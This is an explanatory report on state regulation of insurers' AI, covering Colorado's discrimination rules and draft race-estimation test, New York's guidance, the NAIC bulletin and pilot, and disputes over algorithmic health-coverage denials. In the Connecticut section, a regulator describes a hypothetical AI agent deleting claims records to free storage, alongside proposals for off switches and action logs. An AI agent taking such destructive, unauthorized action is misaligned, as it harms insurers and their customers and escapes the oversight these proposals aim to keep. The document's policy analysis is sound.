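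Virginia could close the gap by applying its rule to any insurer, licensed or not, that prices or refuses coverage for a Virginia resident. It could enforce the rule through brokers, who do need a Virginia license, by requiring them to provide proof that the insurer had tested its model. Some surplus-lines insurers would then stop offering coverage in Virginia, and their customers have often been refused everywhere else. The state would have to decide whether an untested model is worse for those homeowners than no policy at all.

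## Colorado's rules on discrimination by insurers' algorithms

Colorado's AI rule applies to every insurer authorized to do business in the state, so an insurer cannot avoid it by moving its legal home. The rule is based on Senate Bill 21-169, signed in July 2021 and now codified as section 10-3-1104.9 of the state's statutes. The law forbids insurers to use outside data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate against protected groups. The state's Division of Insurance has since finished the rules on governance and record-keeping. As of June 2026, it had not adopted the rule on how insurers should test algorithms for discrimination.

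### What the 2021 law forbids

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* prohibits insurers from unfairly discriminating in any insurance practice because of a person's sex, gender identity, gender expression, sexual orientation, disability, religion, race, color, or national or ethnic origin. It also prohibits insurers from using "external consumer data and information sources", or models that rely on those sources, in a way that unfairly discriminates on the same grounds. The second prohibition operates "pursuant to rules adopted by the commissioner", so its practical effect depends on those rules.

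External consumer data means information that an insurer uses to supplement traditional underwriting or to infer something about a person's lifestyle. The law's examples include credit scores, social media habits, purchases, home ownership, education, occupation and court records. Because the type of data matters more than how advanced the model is, a simple formula that includes a credit score is covered, while a complex model that uses only an applicant's medical history may not be. The law covers marketing, underwriting, pricing, claims and decisions about whether a health plan will pay for treatment. It exempts title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial policies.

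Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination starts with outcomes for groups, regardless of the insurer's intent, whereas the traditional test depends on whether risk justifies the discrimination. Colorado's definition requires that the data correlate with a protected trait, that their use produce a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait, and that the outcome exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs.

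Suppose a credit score predicts car accidents, and using it raises Black drivers' premiums by 12 percent on average. Under the traditional test, the score usually passes if drivers with low scores have costlier claims. Under Colorado's definition, the regulator would also ask whether Black drivers' claims justify the full 12 percent increase. If they justify only 8 percent, the other 4 points could be unfair discrimination. The law does not specify how to measure a "reasonable" correlation, and the legislature left the testing method to the Division.

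### What insurers have to do now

The Division started with life insurance, issuing Regulation 10-1-1, which took effect on November 14, 2023. In December 2024 it proposed extending the regulation to private auto and health insurers, and it adopted the extension on August 20, 2025, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025). The current text, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), took effect that October. The regulation still does not cover home insurance, although the 2021 law does.

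An insurer that uses external consumer data in one of the three lines must have:

- **An inventory.** It lists every external data source and every model that uses one, with version numbers, purposes and outputs, and explains any material change.
- **Governance.** The board or one of its committees oversees the program, senior managers answer for it, and a group drawn from departments such as legal, underwriting and data science works on it.
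- **Monitoring.** The insurer documents how it tests and validates its models and how it watches for drift, which is a decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change.
- **A complaint process.** A customer who gets an adverse decision must receive enough information to take meaningful action.
- **Control of vendors.** The insurer remains responsible for models it buys. A vendor can send its documents straight to the Division, which may help a small insurer whose vendor will not show it how a model works.

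If a model informs a health insurer's decision to deny or modify a request for treatment, the insurer must also ensure that a health care provider acting for it is ultimately responsible for the decision.

The auto insurer in the earlier examples would have these duties if Colorado were one of its twenty states and its pricing model used credit scores or data from a device that tracks driving. The 2025 version of the regulation names such tracking data, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. The regulation also lists "locations", which raises the question of whether a driver's address, which insurers have long used to set rates, counts as external data.

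Each insurer describes its compliance in a report of no more than ten pages, which an officer signs. If the officer cannot attest to compliance, the insurer must submit a plan to correct the problem. Insurers that use no external data file a short statement each year confirming that they don't. The Division can fine an insurer that breaks the rules, suspend its license, or order it to stop.

| Duty | Life insurers | Auto and health insurers |
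|---|---|---|
| Progress report | June 1, 2024 | December 1, 2025 |
| First compliance report | December 1, 2024 | July 1, 2026 |
| Later reports | Each December 1 | Each July 1 |
| Description of bias tests in the report | Waived until a testing rule exists | Waived until a testing rule exists |

The regulation is narrower than the law. The law lists nine kinds of traits, but the required framework has to determine only whether models may discriminate by race. The regulation also requires insurers to remedy discrimination "if detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division". The Division has not established any, so nothing triggers this duty, and an insurer could have a complete inventory and an attentive board without ever having compared outcomes by race. The law's general prohibition still applies, and the commissioner can investigate any insurer's models.

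### The 2023 draft test

The Division did write a test for life insurance. It released a draft on September 27, 2023, and took comments until October 26, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, insurers would have filed their first results in April 2024 and repeated the test every year. The procedure had four steps:

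1. **Estimate race.** The insurer estimates whether each applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or White, from the person's name and location.
2. **Compare approvals.** A logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates how approval rates for each of the first three groups differ from the rate for White applicants. The insurer may control for policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use. If a difference is statistically significant (a p-value below 0.05) and is at least five percentage points, the insurer goes to step 4.
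3. **Compare premiums.** A linear regression does the same for the premium per $1,000 of coverage. The insurer goes to step 4 if a difference is statistically significant and amounts to at least 5 percent of the average premium rate.
4. **Find the variables responsible.** The insurer fits a model with all its variables, then fits it again with estimated race added. If the coefficient on an external variable changes, the draft deems that variable, and any model using it, unfairly discriminatory. The insurer must then fix the problem.

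If the average premium were $1.20 per $1,000 of coverage, the threshold in step 3 would be 6 cents. An insurer that charged Black customers 8 cents more than comparable White customers would have to go on to step 4. That 8-cent difference would be $40 a year on a $500,000 policy.

Step 1 uses a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). It begins with the racial makeup of people who have a given surname, then adjusts the odds for first name and neighborhood. Suppose people with a certain surname are equally likely to be Black or White, so the odds are one to one. The applicant lives in an area that is home to one in 1,000 of the country's Black residents but only one in 4,000 of its White residents, which raises the odds that the applicant is Black to four to one. If the applicant's first name is twice as common among White people, the odds fall to two to one, or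 a probability of about 67 percent. In symbols, for race *r*, surname *s*, first name *f* and location *g*:

P(*r* | *s*, *f*, *g*) ∝ P(*r* | *s*) × P(*f* | *r*) × P(*g* | *r*)

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, names and neighborhoods are unrelated. A Black applicant with a common surname who lives in a mostly White suburb will often get a high probability of being White.

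### How errors in the race estimates change the result

If a life insurer approves 83 percent of its 2,000 Black applicants and 90 percent of its 8,000 White applicants, the true gap is seven percentage points, which is enough to require step 4. This example leaves out the control variables for simplicity.

The insurer does not know anyone's race, so it labels each person with the race that BIFSG estimates is most likely. Suppose it labels 600 of the Black applicants as White and 400 of the White applicants as Black. The effect on the measured gap depends on who those 1,000 people are.

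| | Approval rate, labeled Black | Approval rate, labeled White | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 83.0% | 90.0% | 7.0 points |
| Errors unrelated to approval | 84.6% | 89.5% | 4.9 points |
| Errors that follow neighborhood | 80.0% | 90.5% | 10.5 points |

In the second row, mislabeled applicants have the same approval rates as others of their race. Each labeled group therefore mixes races, which brings the two groups' approval rates closer together. About 78 percent of applicants labeled Black are Black, compared with about 7 percent of those labeled White. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between those shares (about 0.70), which comes to 4.9 points. The insurer therefore passes the test and does not have to examine its variables.

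In the third row, the insurer approves 90 percent of the mislabeled Black applicants, who live in richer, mostly White areas, and 80 percent of the mislabeled White applicants, who live in poorer, mostly Black areas. The overall approval rates by race are the same as before, but the measured gap is now 10.5 points because the labels partly record where people live.

An insurer could correct the second kind of result by using each person's probability of being Black in the regression instead of a single label. That would not correct the third kind, because the errors are related to approval. The draft called for "dummy variables", which normally means one label per person, and did not specify how probable a race had to be before an insurer could assign it as a label.

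A gap is also harder to detect when there are few applicants. If this insurer had only 100 Black and 400 White applicants, a seven-point gap would not be statistically significant even if the insurer knew everyone's race. The draft reduced this problem by adding each year's applications to the earlier ones, but a small insurer could still go years without having to examine its model.

Step 4 has the opposite weakness, since almost any external variable would fail it. Adding race to a regression nearly always changes the other coefficients at least slightly, and in a logistic regression even the coefficients of variables uncorrelated with race can change. Because the draft counted "any difference", an insurer would have to make a correction even if the coefficient on a credit score moved only from 0.40 to 0.39. A rule would need to specify how large a change matters.

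The draft also left out part of the law's definition. The law forbids only outcomes that exceed what losses and costs reasonably explain, but the draft's test never compared the gap with deaths or claims.

### Objections and replies

The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, objected before the testing draft appeared. Its senior actuary called the governance rule the Division proposed in February 2023 "extremely prescriptive" and "unworkable", and said the information it required would not lead to useful analysis, according to Morelli's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*. The complaint about required information has some merit for inventories, because a regulator can collect many documents about a model without learning how the model affects people, but that is also a reason to test outcomes. The trade group later wrote its own version of the testing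 rule, and the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) sent the Division comments on that version.

The American Academy of Actuaries, the actuaries' professional association, said it supported Colorado's effort to prevent unfair discrimination, and its disagreements are mostly about method. Its first recommendation on the Division's draft concerned the required use of BIFSG. The example above shows why the choice of method matters. But the law does not require insurers to ask customers about race, and without BIFSG, most would have no way to run the test. Asking directly would give better data from those who answered, though some applicants would refuse and others might fear that the insurer would use the answer against them. A more modest fix would be to report the likely error with each result and to treat a gap near five points as uncertain rather than as a pass or a failure.

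Actuaries also worried that the law might prohibit legitimate pricing. The Academy told the Division that "sex and disability status are key risk criteria" in life insurance and asked when using them would be unfair, according to Government Technology's *Colorado Aims to Prevent AI-Driven Discrimination in Insurance*. The law addresses much of this concern by letting life insurers keep using medical, family-history and disability information that has a direct, actuarially sound relationship to the risk of death or illness. Insurers must test this information only when a model combines it with external data. The draft test also allowed gender as a control variable.

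The objection is harder to answer when it concerns health, because the draft's controls did not include medical conditions. If one group had a higher rate of serious illness, steps 2 and 3 would show a gap even if the insurer treated equally healthy people identically. Step 4 added the traditional medical factors, but it would almost never clear an insurer under the "any difference" standard. The Division would therefore struggle to defend steps 2 and 3 as only a screen.

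Supporters thought the traditional test had missed real harm. When the law passed, the Consumer Federation of America (2021) welcomed it as the means to end discrimination and make auto insurance prices fair. The legislature was more cautious. It found that outside data varied greatly in reliability, that some models "may lack a sufficient rationale" and that using them might make insurance less available and affordable to protected groups. These are reasons to test, but Colorado has not yet produced evidence of how large the problem is.

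### What Colorado has published

Life insurers had to describe their testing in the reports due in December 2024, and they asked the Colorado Division of Insurance what to write when there was no test. In October 2024 the Division waived the requirement for that year. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) extended the waiver to the December 2025 reports and stated that the Division expected later reports to describe the tests. The Division dropped that deadline on June 10, 2026, when it reissued the bulletin to cover auto and health insurers too. The waiver now lasts until the Division adopts a testing rule, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

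The 2021 law gave the public one regular source of information about results, the Division's required report to legislators each January on its rules and any changes in insurance rates that the law had caused. In its January 2025 presentation, *SMART Act Hearing* (2025), the Colorado Department of Regulatory Agencies said it was reviewing life insurers' first filings and developing a "pioneering quantitative testing methodology". It did not give the number of filings or report any findings or rate changes. It also reported that 55 dental insurers had filed data under a different law and that anyone could look up the results online. The duty to report on the algorithm law expired on July 1, 2025, five months before the first auto and health reports were due.

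Colorado has published no count of the filings under this law, no findings about any insurer's model, no estimate of compliance costs and no enforcement action. The law keeps insurers' filings confidential and protects them from open-records requests, subpoenas and use in private lawsuits. But it lets the commissioner publish data that is combined across many insurers or has their names removed. The Division could therefore report how many insurers use credit scores, or how many could not attest to compliance, without revealing anyone's model.

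Limited funding may partly explain the delay. In its *Final Fiscal Note* (2021), the Colorado Legislative Council Staff expected the Division to write the rules and investigate complaints within its existing budget. The staff also expected outside examiners, paid by insurers, to check compliance during market conduct examinations. State of Reform reported that the Division did hire an algorithm-auditing firm run by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. But designing a statistical test that can withstand insurers' objections is difficult for a state agency with no new funding. A larger agency, or several states together, might have finished sooner.

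### New York's letter and what other states took

New York reached a testing standard by a different route. In July 2024 its Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which explains how the department reads existing discrimination law when insurers use AI or external consumer data for underwriting and pricing. The letter expects an insurer to ask three questions in order:

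1. Does the system have a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group or on similarly situated customers?
2. If so, is there a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation for the effect?
3. If there is, could the insurer meet its business needs with a different variable or method that discriminates less?

The third question comes from employment and lending law, and Colorado's draft had no equivalent. The draft required insurers to fix a variable that failed, but did not require them to look for a better one if the variable's gap was below the threshold.

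| | Colorado's 2023 draft | New York's 2024 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Proposed regulation, not adopted | Guidance, in effect |
| Insurance covered | Life insurance underwriting, including premiums | Underwriting and pricing in many lines |
| How to identify groups | BIFSG only | The insurer's own data or an accepted statistical method |
| Gap that requires more work | Five points in approvals or 5 percent in premiums | No fixed number |
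| Next step | Fix any external variable whose coefficient changes | Explain the gap and look for a less discriminatory alternative |

New York's approach handles justified differences better because it requires an explanation before ruling out a variable. It also gives insurers more discretion. The insurer in the example with a gap of 4.9 points could not stop its analysis just because the gap was below five, but it could choose a different statistic or argue that the gap was not disproportionate. Two insurers with identical models might therefore report different results. Colorado's draft would have produced figures that a regulator could compare across companies, and others need comparable figures to learn from a state's experiment.

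Colorado seems to have borrowed some of its wording from New York. New York's insurance regulator used the phrase "external consumer data and information sources" in the title of a 2019 letter on life insurance, two years before it appeared in Colorado's bill. The phrase is unusual, so Colorado's drafters probably knew the letter. After Colorado published its draft, New York issued a 2024 letter that expanded on the 2019 one and put much more emphasis on statistical testing. New York may have learned from that draft, but the three questions are closer to older civil rights law than to Colorado's regressions.

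Many states have governance requirements similar to Colorado's. The NAIC's model bulletin, which came out weeks after Colorado's first regulation took effect, also calls on insurers to document their models, oversee them and take responsibility for vendors. These similarities do not necessarily show that states copied one another, because they could have relied on the same federal guidance. Government Technology reported that Colorado's approach drew on the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and on a White House document about AI rights.

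The most distinctive part of Colorado's plan, a required race estimate with fixed numerical thresholds, has not spread. The NAIC's bulletin does not prescribe such a test, and New York left the method to insurers. The Colorado General Assembly also left the test out of its 2026 general law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*. That law mainly requires documentation, notices to consumers, correction of inaccurate data and human review of adverse decisions.

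Other states are still deciding how to oversee insurers' use of AI. Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of the AI that insurers use in underwriting and claims, along with a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI systems (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026). Colorado's regulation doesn't require a way to halt a system. California is at an earlier stage. In November 2026, its insurance department was asking insurers how they use AI and planning a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). Officials in both states can read Colorado's regulation and the comments on its draft test, but Colorado's public record doesn't show whether five years of work changed what anyone there pays for insurance.

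## The insurance commissioners' common AI guidance and 12-state pilot

Few states have followed Colorado in writing their own AI rules for insurers. About half have instead issued the model bulletin on insurers' use of AI that the NAIC (2023) adopted on December 4, 2023. In 2026 twelve states also tested a shared set of questions for checking how insurers govern their AI.

### What the bulletin expects

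The bulletin reminds insurers that their decisions must comply with insurance law even when an AI system makes or supports them. It describes a written program that each licensed insurer should keep, covering who in management is responsible for AI, how the company checks its data, how it tests models before and after they go into use, and how it controls systems it buys. Insurers can match the controls to the potential harm, so a tool that drafts marketing emails needs fewer controls than one that denies claims.

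Before buying a model, an insurer should look into the vendor and the data behind the model. Where appropriate, the contract should require the vendor to allow audits by the insurer and to cooperate with regulators. The bulletin encourages tests for errors and bias but does not prescribe a method or set an acceptable gap between groups.

Virginia issued its version in July 2024. If Virginia's examiners inspected the auto insurer in the earlier examples, they could ask for its written program, evidence that employees follow it, the pricing model's test records and the contracts with data vendors. The insurer could show another way that it obeys the law, but it would have trouble defending a price without records of how the model worked.

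A bulletin only interprets existing statutes, so to fine an insurer, a regulator would have to show that the insurer broke one of them. An insurer's failure to keep a written program would probably not be enough.

InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* noted that the drafters also left bias and harm undefined and used the term "adverse consumer outcomes" instead. Under the bulletin's definition, an outcome is adverse only if it harms the consumer in a way that violates standards the insurance department already enforces. A credit score that passes a state's traditional test for unfair discrimination would therefore pass under the bulletin, even though Colorado's law might forbid how an insurer uses it.

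### How the bulletin spread

By the end of 2024, about a year after the NAIC adopted the bulletin, 20 states and the District of Columbia had issued it, according to the dates in an NAIC list (2026). States adopted it far faster than the model law on data security. The bulletin needed no legislative votes, and insurers had less reason to fight a text that created no new legal duties.

Fear of a federal takeover explains the states' response to the 1999 deadline on agent licensing better than it explains how quickly they issued the AI bulletin. By March 2025, before the House passed its moratorium on state AI rules, 24 jurisdictions had issued it. Only Hawaii joined them over the next year. Mississippi followed on July 22, 2026, with the Mississippi Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2026), which opens in almost the same words as the NAIC's text. The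 total is now at least 25 states and the District.

None of the four most populous states, where about a third of Americans live, is on the list. California, New York and Texas have their own guidance, which in California and Texas is older than the bulletin. Colorado has its own regulation. Florida is neither on the list nor among the states listed with their own guidance or regulation.

States that issued the bulletin could also change it. The Connecticut Insurance Department (2024) announced its version that February and required insurers based in the state to certify their compliance every year. The NAIC's text has no such requirement, as the law firm Day Pitney pointed out in *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024). But the new bulletin replaced an earlier Connecticut notice on insurers' use of big data, which had its own certification requirement. Day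 Pitney wondered whether the state was softening its stance on data.

In May 2025 an NAIC working group asked whether the states also needed uniform statutory requirements, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Update on NAIC's Consideration of AI Model Law for Insurers* (2025).

### What insurers reported about their use of AI

The NAIC has surveyed four kinds of insurers about AI. In reports published between December 2022 and December 2023, 88 percent of auto insurers, 70 percent of home insurers and 58 percent of life insurers said they were using AI, planning to use it or planning to explore it. A May 2025 report on health insurers found that 84 percent were already using it.

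The health figure counts only current use, while the other three include planned use, so the gap between health and life insurers is probably wider than the percentages show. The auto figure is also old, since those companies answered in 2021, before ChatGPT came out. All four surveys measured how common AI was, not whether it made prices or claims decisions better or worse for customers.

Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told the working group in August 2026 that insurers mostly used AI in underwriting to turn unstructured information, such as documents, into structured data. In claims, they often used it to summarize files for adjusters. Agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps toward a goal without a person approving each one, was mostly in early pilots. When he asked companies how they governed AI, their most consistent answer was that a human was in the loop. He said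 most of that came from conversation, and he had not seen much documentation.

### The four exhibits

The bulletin tells insurers what records to keep but gives examiners little help in judging them. The working group therefore wrote a set of questions, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Version 5.0, from late August 2026, appears in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), a set of meeting materials. It has four optional exhibits:

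| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | Who sets the scope |
|---|---|---|
| A | Counts of AI systems and models in 13 areas, from marketing to reinsurance, plus an inventory of models | The regulator picks the areas; either side can set the dollar threshold for a material financial effect |
| B | Its written AI program, described in a narrative or a checklist | The regulator can limit the questions |
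| C | Fifteen items on each high-risk model, including its limits, its last test and any regulatory action over it | The insurer sets the criteria for high risk |
| D | The sources and uses of 24 named types of data, such as aerial images, criminal convictions and voice analysis | The regulator can drop types or add others |

Regulators may start with exhibit A and stop there if the insurer makes little use of AI. The auto insurer would list its pricing model in exhibit A. If it rated the model as high risk, it would describe in exhibit C, in its own words, how it tested the model for unfair discrimination and when it last did so. Exhibit C has no standard table of prices or denials by group, so an examiner who wanted one would have to add the question.

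The working group also had to decide whether generalized linear models, which insurers have long used to set prices, count as AI. Suppose the auto insurer starts with a premium of $1,000, multiplies it by 1.4 for a driver under 25 and by 0.9 for low mileage, and charges $1,260. A generalized linear model estimates those multipliers from past claims. Version 5.0 treats such models as machine learning because they can also produce unfair discrimination, but insurers count them in a separate column so that a regulator can exclude them. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC was broadening the pilot's scope.

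This definition is wide, even though the organization had complained that federal moratorium drafts were broad enough to cover insurers' spreadsheets. The two positions are compatible because a broad definition removes state oversight when it is in a moratorium but only adds questions when it is in a questionnaire. Insurers could still fairly object to the number of questions added.

### What insurers objected to and what changed

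Trade groups for life, health, property, mutual and reinsurance companies objected to the pilot in a letter of December 5, 2025. They wrote that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but not for companies, had no set length, and could be part of a real examination. They added that companies could apparently face penalties for what regulators found, and that the pilot might begin before the NAIC had released a final version for comment. The letter appears in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*.

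The complaint about the final version is weak, because a pilot is meant to improve a text before it becomes final. The worry about penalties was reasonable. *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, advised insurers to treat a request as both a chance to shape the rules and "a de facto early exam-style inquiry". The NAIC later said the pilot would end around September 2026, and version 5.0 states that the questions create no new requirements for an insurer's AI program. It does not promise that regulators will ignore violations of existing law they find.

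A comment letter to the NAIC on version 2.0 raised a separate objection to Exhibit D. It called part of the draft "very broad" and suggested leaving the data questions to the NAIC's privacy working group. The NAIC kept the exhibit, which still covers race and ethnicity, but added a note that regulators may want to adapt the list to the type of insurance.

Some other changes reduced the work for companies. An insurer that already keeps an inventory of its AI systems can offer that instead of filling in exhibit A. If it has already given the same information to any state, it can say so, and the regulator may accept the earlier answer. Accredited states accept one another's financial examinations in a similar way, but here a regulator needs no reason to refuse. If all twenty of the auto insurer's states sent the questions and each wanted fresh answers, the supplement would multiply the insurer's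 paperwork even though every state used the same form.

Other changes in version 5.0 added work through questions about how models reach their results, how the company oversees vendors' models, and whether it cut staff when it introduced a system that affects consumers. An earlier draft, the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool*, listed product review and form filing among the occasions for using the questions. Version 5.0 omits both and concentrates on examinations and financial analysis. Regulators could still use the questions to review a new pricing model before the insurer uses it.

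Insurers also want to know who will see their answers. The supplement leaves confidentiality to the law of the requesting state, so the same inventory could have different protection in Virginia and Wisconsin. The regulators' own security became an issue in the summer of 2026, after an incident at the NAIC described in its minutes as a cybersecurity event. At the August meeting recorded in the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026), Florida's commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, asked for a security review of a separate NAIC project, a portal through which insurers would report data breaches.

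The working group planned two more drafts and two comment periods before a vote at the fall national meeting. The NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026) lists the meeting for November 14–17 in Dallas. The schedule was tight, because the survey of participating companies was to stay open until September 30, less than seven weeks before the meeting, and the NAIC expected that some states might not finish their pilots by then. It is unclear whether the members adopted the supplement at the meeting.

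### The pilot as an experiment

The pilot began in March 2026 with twelve states: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Four of them (California, Colorado, Florida and Louisiana) had not issued the model bulletin, so states that disagreed about the guidance were still willing to test the questions. State officials met almost every week to compare experiences.

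All twelve states worked from the same exhibits, and companies answered one central survey about the process. States could vary almost everything else. Some added the questions to a market conduct or financial examination they had already planned, while others sent them as a stand-alone questionnaire. Each state could also change the questions or add its own.

The pilot was a good way to find confusing questions. Companies and regulators reported problems, and within six months the working group had rewritten definitions, separated AI systems from individual models and removed a repetitive column. Nicole Crockett, a Florida official, said the pilot was effective because the states collaborated. She took part in it, but the revisions support her view.

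The pilot was a poor way to compare insurers or methods of oversight. Suppose Virginia and Wisconsin both sent exhibit A to the auto insurer, which has eight models that could cause financial losses: two of more than $10 million each, four of between $1 million and $10 million, and two of less than $1 million. The insurer would report six models to Virginia if the state set the threshold for a material effect at $1 million, but only two to Wisconsin if that state let the company use its own threshold of $10 million. Someone comparing the two forms might conclude that the insurer took much less risk in Wisconsin, even though its models were the same in both states.

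Exhibit C has a similar problem, since an insurer with strict criteria might list ten high-risk models while a careless competitor lists none. A regulator who sent examiners to the careless company could catch this, but one who relied on a questionnaire might not. The choice between examinations and questionnaires is therefore the most interesting difference among the states, but it is hard to learn from because states chose their own method. If examinations turned up more problems, those states might have picked companies they already doubted.

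The twelve states could have learned more at little extra cost. Officials in each state could have randomly chosen which companies got an examination and which got a questionnaire, with ten fixed core questions. They could then have checked a sample of the questionnaire answers against company files and recorded how many hours each method took. That would have shown whether the cheaper method misses much and measured the burden that companies complained about, for which the August minutes give no figure.

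Even that design would test the questions rather than the effect of AI on customers. At the August committee meeting, Yaworsky described a comparison that came closer to measuring that effect. A health insurer had run its usual claims process, which involved people, against one that was almost fully automated, and he said the automated process gave more accurate and better results. Most people he discussed it with still preferred substantial human involvement. His secondhand account of one company's test is weak evidence about accuracy, but it suggests that states could still disagree about human involvement even if they had better measurements.

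Collecting comparable figures regularly might help more than another pilot. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, which reviews the NAIC's four surveys, proposes adding a section on AI to the annual statements that insurers already file. Every company would answer the same questions on the same date, provided the NAIC set the definitions that the supplement leaves to insurers and individual states.

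### Vendors' data and models

Small insurers may struggle to get answers from their vendors. Another risk, Imsirovic told the working group, is that a single weakness can affect many companies at once, while each insurer sees only its own dependence on a vendor. State regulators can see across companies, so they are better placed than any insurer to notice such a weakness.

Another NAIC working group has drafted a framework for outside data and models used in pricing and underwriting property and casualty insurance. Vendors would register with regulators and certify their compliance. The group received 11 comment letters, and Jason Lapham of Colorado summarized their main themes for the August committee meeting. Commenters objected that vendors would have to certify things they could not control and that vendors' filings might not be reliably protected in every state. They said registration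 might not be voluntary in practice, because regulators could restrict the use of unregistered products. They also wanted an objective definition of a "material change" in a model and said the draft would duplicate filings that states already require.

The first objection is fairly simple to answer because a vendor could certify its training data and its own tests, leaving the insurer responsible for how it uses the model. The second, about confidentiality, is harder to resolve without Congress or matching state laws, because a filing is protected only to the extent that the least protective state holding a copy protects it. The third objection is probably correct, but a truly voluntary register would attract the vendors that regulators worry about least.

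The framework would reduce duplication if states accepted one registration in place of fifty sets of questions to insurers, but would add to it if they kept asking insurers their own questions too. Lapham hoped the framework would be ready for adoption in Dallas, but it is unclear whether the NAIC adopted it.

### Connecticut's proposal to halt AI systems

By the end of 2026, two of the pilot states were also acting on their own. Insurance Journal reported that California, just after months of testing common questions about AI, was asking insurers its own. Connecticut had proposed ongoing tests and halting mechanisms, as Rodriguez reported on December 4.

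The proposal addresses a problem that regulators had discussed at the August working group meeting, where Connecticut's commissioner, Joshua Hershman, asked how to match oversight to different types of AI. Imsirovic's presentation had recommended that insurers using agentic systems test the systems' permissions, log their actions and be able to shut them off and return to a safe state. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada told the group that an employee can correct the mistake when a chatbot misinforms a customer, but an AI agent that deletes an insurer's claims records to free up storage could do damage the company never recovers from.

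A requirement to halt a system also needs some detail to be useful. Suppose the auto insurer lets an agent settle windshield claims, and a software update causes it to reject every claim from drivers with a particular policy. An off switch would stop new rejections, but helping the 300 drivers already turned down would require a log of the agent's decisions and someone with the authority to reopen them.

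Ongoing tests could also catch changes in what a system can do when the model stays the same. Imsirovic cited work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which frontier models performed 59 percent better in simulated cyberattacks when given ten times the computing budget, with no retraining. Insurance models do different work, but a company could similarly give an approved claims model new tools or wider permissions. An inventory an insurer completed in March might not describe what the system could do in December.

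Connecticut's plan could start a new split among the states, or others could adopt a similar rule. Version 5.0 of the supplement already covers how insurers judge the autonomy of their AI systems and whether the systems' actions are reversible, so Connecticut would be turning questions the states share into requirements. If Connecticut acted alone, the cost to insurers would depend on what it required. An insurer that built an off switch for Connecticut could also use it in the other nineteen states where it operates. Continuing tests could cost more if each state wanted its own method, data and reporting dates.

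## AI in health coverage denials, and where state authority ends

In September 2026 Connecticut set rules for AI in the health plans that cover its state employees, as Golvala (2026) reported in *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*. A state can set the terms for a plan it pays for, but it has far less power over the plans that most large private employers run, or over private Medicare plans, even if one company uses the same software to review treatment for all of them.

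### How software reviews a request for treatment

For many services, health insurers check whether treatment is medically necessary, a process called utilization review. They can do this before the treatment (prior authorization), during it or afterwards. Insurers have long used decision trees to approve requests, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research group KFF. Newer AI tools learn from past claims to predict whether a plan will cover a service.

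In a typical review, the doctor's office sends the insurer the diagnosis, the proposed treatment and supporting records, and software compares them with the plan's criteria. The software can approve a request that meets the criteria within seconds, and it passes the rest to a nurse or doctor, sometimes with a recommendation. Because it determines which requests a busy reviewer sees, it can influence denials even if it only issues approvals.

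The simplest failure is a missing or incorrect record. A model can also be wrong about a particular patient even if it is right on average. For example, software might forecast 14 days in a nursing facility after a hip fracture because that was the median stay for past patients. Half of those patients needed longer, perhaps because they lived alone or had diabetes. If the insurer treats the forecast as a limit, it will end coverage too early for patients like them.

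Stanford researchers warned that past decisions can also be poor training data, Tahir and Norman reported in *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*. If an insurer denied 120 of 1,000 past requests, 40 of them wrongly, a model that reproduced all 1,000 decisions would look perfectly accurate and repeat the 40 mistakes. KFF describes a different error, in which algorithms that used health spending as a stand-in for medical need underestimated the needs of Black patients, who often had lower spending because they had less access to care.

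### The dispute over nH Predict

The families of two deceased members of Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, sued UnitedHealth Group in 2023. The suit alleges that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny care that patients' policies covered, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The plaintiffs say the program overrode doctors' decisions.

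UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson said the tool helps staff tell families and caregivers what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The news outlet STAT had reported that managers wanted employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. If that report is correct, the software could have controlled coverage in practice even though employees formally made the decisions.

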